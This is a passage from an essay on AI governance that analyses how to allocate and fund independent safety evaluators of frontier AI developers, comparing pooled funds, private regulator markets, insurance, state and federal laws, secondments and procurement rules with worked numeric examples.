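Even with perfect data, there would be very few leading developers to compare. If three developers are ranked by safety staff and again by incident rate, the two rankings have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly by luck.

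Comparisons inside a single developer would be more informative. OpenAI, for instance, could randomly choose which of its training runs outside assessors examine first, then compare incidents in those runs with incidents in the others. The culture, managers and monitoring systems would be much the same for both groups. The comparison would probably understate the benefit of outside assessment, because staff who learned about a fault in one run would presumably fix it in all of them.

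## What rules would allocate these resources better?

Suppose an official has to divide three teams of evaluators among three AI developers. The first team at a developer is worth 6, in arbitrary units, because it finds the most serious problems, and a second team adds 2. If the developers choose for themselves, the most attractive one might get two teams, another one team and the third none, for a total of 14. Assigning one team to each developer would bring the total to 18.

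But the official can't gain those four extra units just by assigning the teams. If the third developer gives its team no useful access, assigning one team to each developer yields only 12, which is less than the developers' own choices achieve. If the third team can do a fraction *q* of its normal work, the total is 12 + 6*q*, so the assignment improves on the developers' choices only when *q* is above one third.

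The third developer will cooperate voluntarily only if it expects to gain at least as much as it loses (its participation constraint). If it expects to gain $5 million in trust and lose $20 million through leaks and embarrassment, it will refuse. A $1 million fine for refusing wouldn't change its decision, but a $15 million fine would. Strict rules against leaks might cut the expected loss to $10 million, in which case a $5 million fine would be enough. Protecting a developer's secrets can therefore partly replace compulsion.

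### A fund that developers pay into but don't control

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that developers pay for evaluation but have no say in who does it. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed or designated by a government or other authority, would check AI systems against stated safety criteria. Some of the paper's authors belong to organizations that may do this work, so they could gain from a larger market for it.

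Their design divides the job among several institutions:

- An oversight body decides which organizations qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work. An expert in classroom tutoring software would not automatically qualify to assess a model's hacking skills.
- Companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund in advance. The fees depend on how many kinds of model a company has, how much they change and how hard they are to assess.
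- A fund administrator chooses an IVO for each job and pays it. The administrator operates under the oversight body but has separate governance, and neither companies nor IVOs help to run it.
- An arbitrator makes binding decisions when a company and an IVO disagree about access.

To get a job, an IVO submits a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. The administrator rejects bids that are technically weak or insecure and compares prices only among the rest. A company can object that the chosen IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it can't ask for a friendlier one. The administrator pays IVOs for completed stages of the work, whatever they find, and they can't sell the company advice on how to fix any faults.

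If a company withholds evidence, the IVO can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. The third developer in the opening example could still give its team only a desk, but it couldn't present the result as a pass.

The oversight body then re-examines some of the IVOs' evaluations at random, along with those that matter most and those that attract credible complaints. An IVO that reached unsupported conclusions has to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one that keeps making serious mistakes can lose its designation. The fund also keeps a reserve to pay for retests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block them.

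Suppose an evaluator would lose $20 million in future business if it were caught being lenient. If the oversight body rechecks one evaluation in five and a recheck detects leniency half the time, the chance of discovery is 10% and the expected loss is $2 million. When developers choose their own evaluators, leniency might easily be worth that much in repeat business. Under the fund, the developer can't rehire the evaluator, so leniency might be worth only $500,000, perhaps through a later job at the developer. The pollution experiment in Gujarat, which combined central payment, random assignment and repeat measurements, is the best evidence that this combination can work.

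Kalkar and colleagues also point to existing funds, but these comparisons are weaker than they look. American public companies and brokers pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to fund its supervision of auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies have paid for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but the government does the reviewing. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. The board still needs Meta to keep adding money.

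A pooled fund might also shift capture to its administrator, because developers who can't influence their evaluator will try to influence whoever runs the fund. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms, published rules and conflict disclosures for the committee that oversees assignments. These measures would help with financial conflicts but not with shared opinions. Evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social and professional circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. A government could also abuse the power to assign evaluators, for example by sending the harshest one to a developer it is in a dispute with. Developers would have reason to worry about this after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

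Expertise is harder to supply than money. Most of the institutions in the design don't exist, and there are no agreed standards for deciding who is a competent evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what can already be checked, such as technical skill and record-keeping, and add requirements as the science improves. If a law required six assessments at once and only three qualified teams existed, developers would have to wait or the oversight body would have to lower its standards.

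Waiting is a serious problem because, according to the same paper, leading developers release a new model about every two months. An assessment that takes four months, as Apollo Research's does at OpenAI, would finish after about two more models had been released, even without the time spent on bids and arbitration. The administrator could instead assign a team to a developer for a year, before anyone knows which models the developer will release. But the team would make more friends there over time, so it would eventually have to move on.

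Money looks like the smallest difficulty, because the total is small for the industry. If five developers each needed four assessments a year at $1 million each, and rechecks, research and administration added another 50%, the fund would need $30 million a year, or an average of $6 million per developer. That is 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.012% for one with $50 billion, so the fees should depend partly on size.

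### Letting developers choose their regulator

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a system that would still let developers choose who oversees them. A government would set safety targets and license private regulators to meet them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, monitor compliance and compete for developers' business. The government would check whether the regulators met the targets and could revoke their licences if they didn't. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators.

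Competition among regulators could produce better methods. For example, one regulator might charge a developer $10 million a year for monthly inspections, while another charges $4 million for continuous monitoring with software it has built. If both meet the government's target, the developer will choose the second and save $6 million a year. A government that wrote the rules itself might have made monthly inspections compulsory, and would probably have been slow to change that requirement.

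But developers would be just as happy to pay $4 million to a regulator that ignores safety problems. Only the threat of losing its licence would deter a regulator from doing this, and that threat is weak if the target concerns rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator keeps each of its five developers' yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, while a lax one allows 1%. After ten years, the good one has a 95% chance of a clean record (0.999⁵⁰) and the lax one still has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰). The targets would therefore have to include things that happen often enough to measure, such as how many simulated incidents a developer detects.

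This design is more exposed to capture than the pooled fund, because the private regulator needs the developer's business and also writes the developer's rules. Kalkar and colleagues would separate these roles, with IVOs supplying evidence and governments, courts and buyers deciding what to do about it. Private regulators would also be hard to punish. If there were only three and one lost its licence, the other two would have to take on all its developers at once, so the government might hesitate to revoke a licence.

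Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government agency, which would help them recruit experts, but they would hire many of them from the developers' safety teams and from evaluators like METR. Once the government had set its targets and licensed enough private regulators, they could update their rules faster than a legislature. Competition would hold fees down, but fees may fall either because a regulator is efficient or because it inspects less.

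An insurer has a better reason to want an accurate evaluation, because it pays when something goes wrong. If it covers a $10 billion loss and the true yearly risk is 1%, it should expect to pay $100 million a year. If it trusts an evaluator's estimate of 0.1% and so charges the developer $10 million a year, it loses $90 million a year on average. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether insurers could make frontier AI developers safer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company didn't fund the paper.

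Insurance can also make developers more careless, because somebody else will pay for their accidents. Insurers have to offset this by inspecting developers, charging riskier ones more, or refusing to cover those that ignore safety rules. They don't always do so, and some have charged too little to win customers. Trout therefore prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks this is unlikely unless a government makes such insurance compulsory.

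An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the most it might have to pay. If its policy covers up to $10 billion, it gains nothing by keeping an accident's cost to $20 billion rather than $100 billion. The worst risks of AI involve losses larger than any insurer could pay.

### What the new laws require

None of the state laws that passed in 2026 creates a pooled fund for evaluations, and only Illinois requires developers to undergo one.

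| Measure | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | no | a developer that wants one | the developer may, but not according to the result |
| California AB 1405 | no | the company seeking an audit, presumably | not established |
| Illinois SB 315 | yes, yearly from 2028 for large developers | the developer | the developer may, but not according to the result |
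| Connecticut HB 5222 | no, a voluntary pilot | not established | not established |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | yes, yearly or every six months depending on size | apparently the developer | not established |
| White House Accord | no | apparently the developer | not established |

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the California law, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but those that do get a small legal advantage, because an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence if someone sues them, though it doesn't settle the case. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they would be helping to write the criteria for the organizations that evaluate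 their employers.

From January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors on a state register to sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature's digest of the final law mentions only the period of the audit. An auditor who wants a well-paid job at a developer can therefore apparently apply as soon as the report is finished, which gives her a reason to be lenient.

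Registration also costs money before any audits take place. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cited the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version cited a letter in which the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that the audit industry was still developing and that audits were costly.

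Illinois comes closest to solving the assignment problem because its law requires developers to give auditors access. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Auditors must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can require auditors to read the material on site and can restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

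But the developer still picks the auditor, and five developers could all choose the same lenient one. The law limits a developer's influence over its auditor by banning payment that depends on the result and barring either side from having a financial interest in the other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would presumably rule Goodfire out as Anthropic's auditor, though not as OpenAI's. Friendships like those between METR's staff and developers' employees don't appear to disqualify an auditor, but the auditor has to list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

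The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer obeys the law and follows its own published safety framework. A developer can pass by promising little and doing it, while one that promises a lot has to explain itself if it misses a single target. This gives developers a reason to promise less, as several leading ones have already done with their pledges to pause.

The penalties are also small. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists failing to have an audit among the violations that carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. A developer that skipped every audit for five years would owe at most $13 million if each missed audit counted as one violation. In the opening example, the third developer loses $15 million more than it gains each time it lets evaluators in, so it would rather pay the fines. A real developer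 would also have to explain to customers and investors why it was breaking the law, which could easily cost it more than the fines.

Governing (2026) reported that AI companies backed the Illinois bill, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. They may have wanted a rule that also binds their competitors, or been content with a law that lets them pick their auditor. They will have few auditors to choose from at first. Latham & Watkins warns that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

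Connecticut's smaller pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers, and a policy institute will report on the results (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs, describes the scheme as voluntary. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A pilot is a sensible way to learn how verification works, but companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so it will provide little evidence about how to deal with reluctant ones.

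The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these laws. According to BillTrack50, large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, and very large ones would also need licensed IVOs to assess whether the framework is good enough. The second requirement would close the loophole for developers that promise little. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor of the bill, defines a very large developer as one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that the assessments would take place at least every six months, with timely access to unredacted material, and that IVOs could lose their licences if they were no longer independent.

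Developers would choose among licensed evaluators, much as they would in Hadfield and Clark's market, except that the IVOs would judge developers' rules instead of writing them. The bill went to House committees in July, and LegiScan's copy of its record shows no further progress. The bill grew out of a broader June draft that, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Such protection would encourage more organizations to become evaluators, but careless evaluators would have less to lose.

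In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Since it doesn't specify how the audits should work, a company could apparently satisfy it by hiring any auditor it likes and telling the public very little. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation. The accord may still help if companies that have promised an audit find it harder to oppose a law requiring one.

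Developers are also trying to shape future regulation. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that would kill 50 or more people or do $1 billion in damage. They object that such a high threshold ignores the more common harms of AI. Even someone who cares only about catastrophes might worry about waiting until a risk is imminent, because it may then be too late to do much.

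### Moving people and sharing their work

A government can send an evaluator to a developer, but it can't reasonably order a safety researcher to work for a company she distrusts. A secondment, in which a researcher works elsewhere for a fixed period and keeps her old job, makes such a move less risky for her. In the earlier example with six safety teams, lending one team from a developer with all six to a developer with none cuts the total risk from 8.1% to 4.25%.

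A developer has little reason to lend safety researchers to a rival, since it would give up a team and most of the benefit would go to the rival and the public. The borrower would have to let a rival's employees see its unreleased models. Secondments to a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute seem more realistic. But a researcher who will return to OpenAI next year shouldn't evaluate OpenAI, and she would also have a conflict of interest in evaluating Anthropic, because a harsh report would help her employer. She could more safely work on test methods that every evaluator can use.

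Developers can share research without anyone changing employers, but each would like the others to pay for it. For example, a safety method might cost $30 million to develop and be worth $10 million to each of five developers. None would pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays $6 million and gains $4 million. A developer that drops out still gets the published method and gains $10 million, while the other four pay $7.5 million each. If two drop out, the remaining three pay $10 million each and gain nothing. Trout lists such spillovers among the reasons that developers do too little safety research.

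Compulsory contributions from developers would fund safety work that benefits all of them. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the pooled fund for shared methods, training and new evaluators. A mutual insurer would also have a reason to fund research that any member could use, because all members would share the cost of an accident at any one of them.

Developers that cooperate directly have to consider antitrust law. Felstead examines the risk that they could limit output, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange sensitive commercial information. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold is probably the hardest to defend, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less. Sharing reports of accidents and near misses should be easier to defend, provided the reports leave out prices and product plans. Having one developer study deception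 while another studies biological risks would avoid duplicated work, but even that agreement would need care.

Until 2024, joint guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission recognized that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers. That year, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on cooperation over AI safety. Felstead suggests adapting existing laws on joint research and information sharing. He also describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already use it to share some information and support independent safety research, though few details of how the sharing works are public.

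Antitrust law is also right to forbid some agreements that developers might defend on safety grounds. For example, if developers agreed not to hire one another's safety researchers, small teams would be more stable, but the researchers would lose bargaining power over pay and the ability to leave an employer that breaks its promises.

Non-compete clauses similarly restrict movement, and they also waste labour. If ten safety researchers a year each had to wait nine months before joining a competitor, the field would lose seven and a half years of work. Extending California's ban on these clauses would mainly matter for developers elsewhere, such as DeepMind. It would help both reckless and careful developers hire. A narrower rule could let researchers work for a public institute or nonprofit evaluator while they wait, as long as they kept their old employer's secrets and didn't evaluate it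 or its competitors.

Publicly funded posts would give researchers an alternative to working for a developer. At $500,000 each, 30 posts would cost $15 million a year. If 20 of the researchers came from other safety jobs, the money would add only ten people to the field, at $1.5 million a year each. The other 20 might be more useful as independent researchers, but somebody would have to replace them. Training new people is slower but probably a better use of some of the money. The posts might also have to be outside the civil service, because government pay scales would put off many of the people they are meant to attract.

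### Making safety count in contracts

A buyer can set a minimum safety standard for a contract or give bids points for safety. In the earlier procurement example, the models of developers A, B and C had a 1%, 2.5% and 5% chance of serious failure. The buyer could account for this risk by adding a penalty to each price for every percentage point of risk and choosing the lowest total.

| Penalty per percentage point | A | B | C | Winner |
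|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $100 million | $95 million | $80 million | C |
| $4 million | $104 million | $105 million | $100 million | C |
| $6 million | $106 million | $110 million | $110 million | A |
| $10 million | $110 million | $120 million | $130 million | A |

A failure would cost this buyer $1 billion, so the correct penalty is $10 million per point. A $4 million penalty looks like a serious commitment to safety but doesn't change who wins the contract. Buyers should publish the size of the penalty, because people can learn very little from the claim that safety "counts" in a decision.

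A minimum standard is simpler. If the buyer accepts only models with a risk below 2%, A is the only eligible developer. But then only the buyer's budget limits A's price, whereas under the $10 million penalty, B would win once A charged more than $110 million. Still, a minimum protects the public even if the official in charge doesn't care about safety and would have chosen a tiny penalty.

Both methods depend on measuring the risk accurately. With the $10 million penalty, C would win if an evaluation put its risk at 2.9% instead of 5%, and an $80 million contract gives it a strong incentive to look for an evaluator who will report the lower figure. A buyer that scores safety should therefore choose the evaluator itself or leave the choice to a body like Kalkar and colleagues' fund administrator.

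If ten government agencies each paid for their own $1 million assessment of the same model, they would spend $10 million and take up a lot of scarce evaluators' time. They could share one assessment, but Kalkar and colleagues say a result should apply only to a particular use. A model that is safe for drafting emails may still be unfit to screen job applicants. The agencies could instead share a $1 million assessment and add a $200,000 check for each agency's use, which would cost $3 million in all.

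Common requirements would also protect a careful developer from losing contracts to less careful ones. Developers could agree among themselves to refuse the same dangerous uses, but competitors who agree on their terms of sale risk antitrust action. It is safer for buyers or legislators to set the requirements. However, they can make mistakes, and a common requirement, such as the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", spreads a mistake to every contract.

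Government contracts can even persuade a reluctant developer to admit outside evaluators. The third developer in the opening example expected to gain $5 million from an evaluation and lose $20 million. Suppose the government bought only from developers that admit independent evaluators, and its business was worth $20 million in profit to this developer. The developer would then expect to gain $25 million against the same $20 million loss, so it would let them in without the threat of a fine. This would not work on a developer with no government customers, and it would work poorly on one whose model the government can't do without.
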